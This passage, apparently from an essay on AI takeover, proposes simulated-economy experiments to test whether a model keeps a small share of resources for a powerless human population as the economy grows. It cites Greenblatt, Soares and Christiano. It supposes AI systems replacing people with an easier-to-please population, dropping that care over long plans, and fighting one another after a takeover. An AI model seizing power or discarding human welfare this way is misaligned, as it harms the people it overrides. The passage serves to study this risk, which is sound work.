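Researchers could also test which kind of slight care a model has. They could put it in charge of a simulated economy that includes a small population with nothing to trade, then make the economy a thousand times larger. If the model kept giving up the same small share to keep the population alive, it would have the kind of care Greenblatt expects. If it stopped once that share could buy a lot of something else, his critic would be right about that model. To test Soares's prediction, researchers could offer the model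 the chance to replace the population with one that was easier to please.

The test would have to run over many decisions. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that a slight preference may appear when a model gives a quick answer but disappear over a long plan, because every step is another chance to choose something it prefers more. In some tests, several models should also compete for the same resources, because Christiano thought war between AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.
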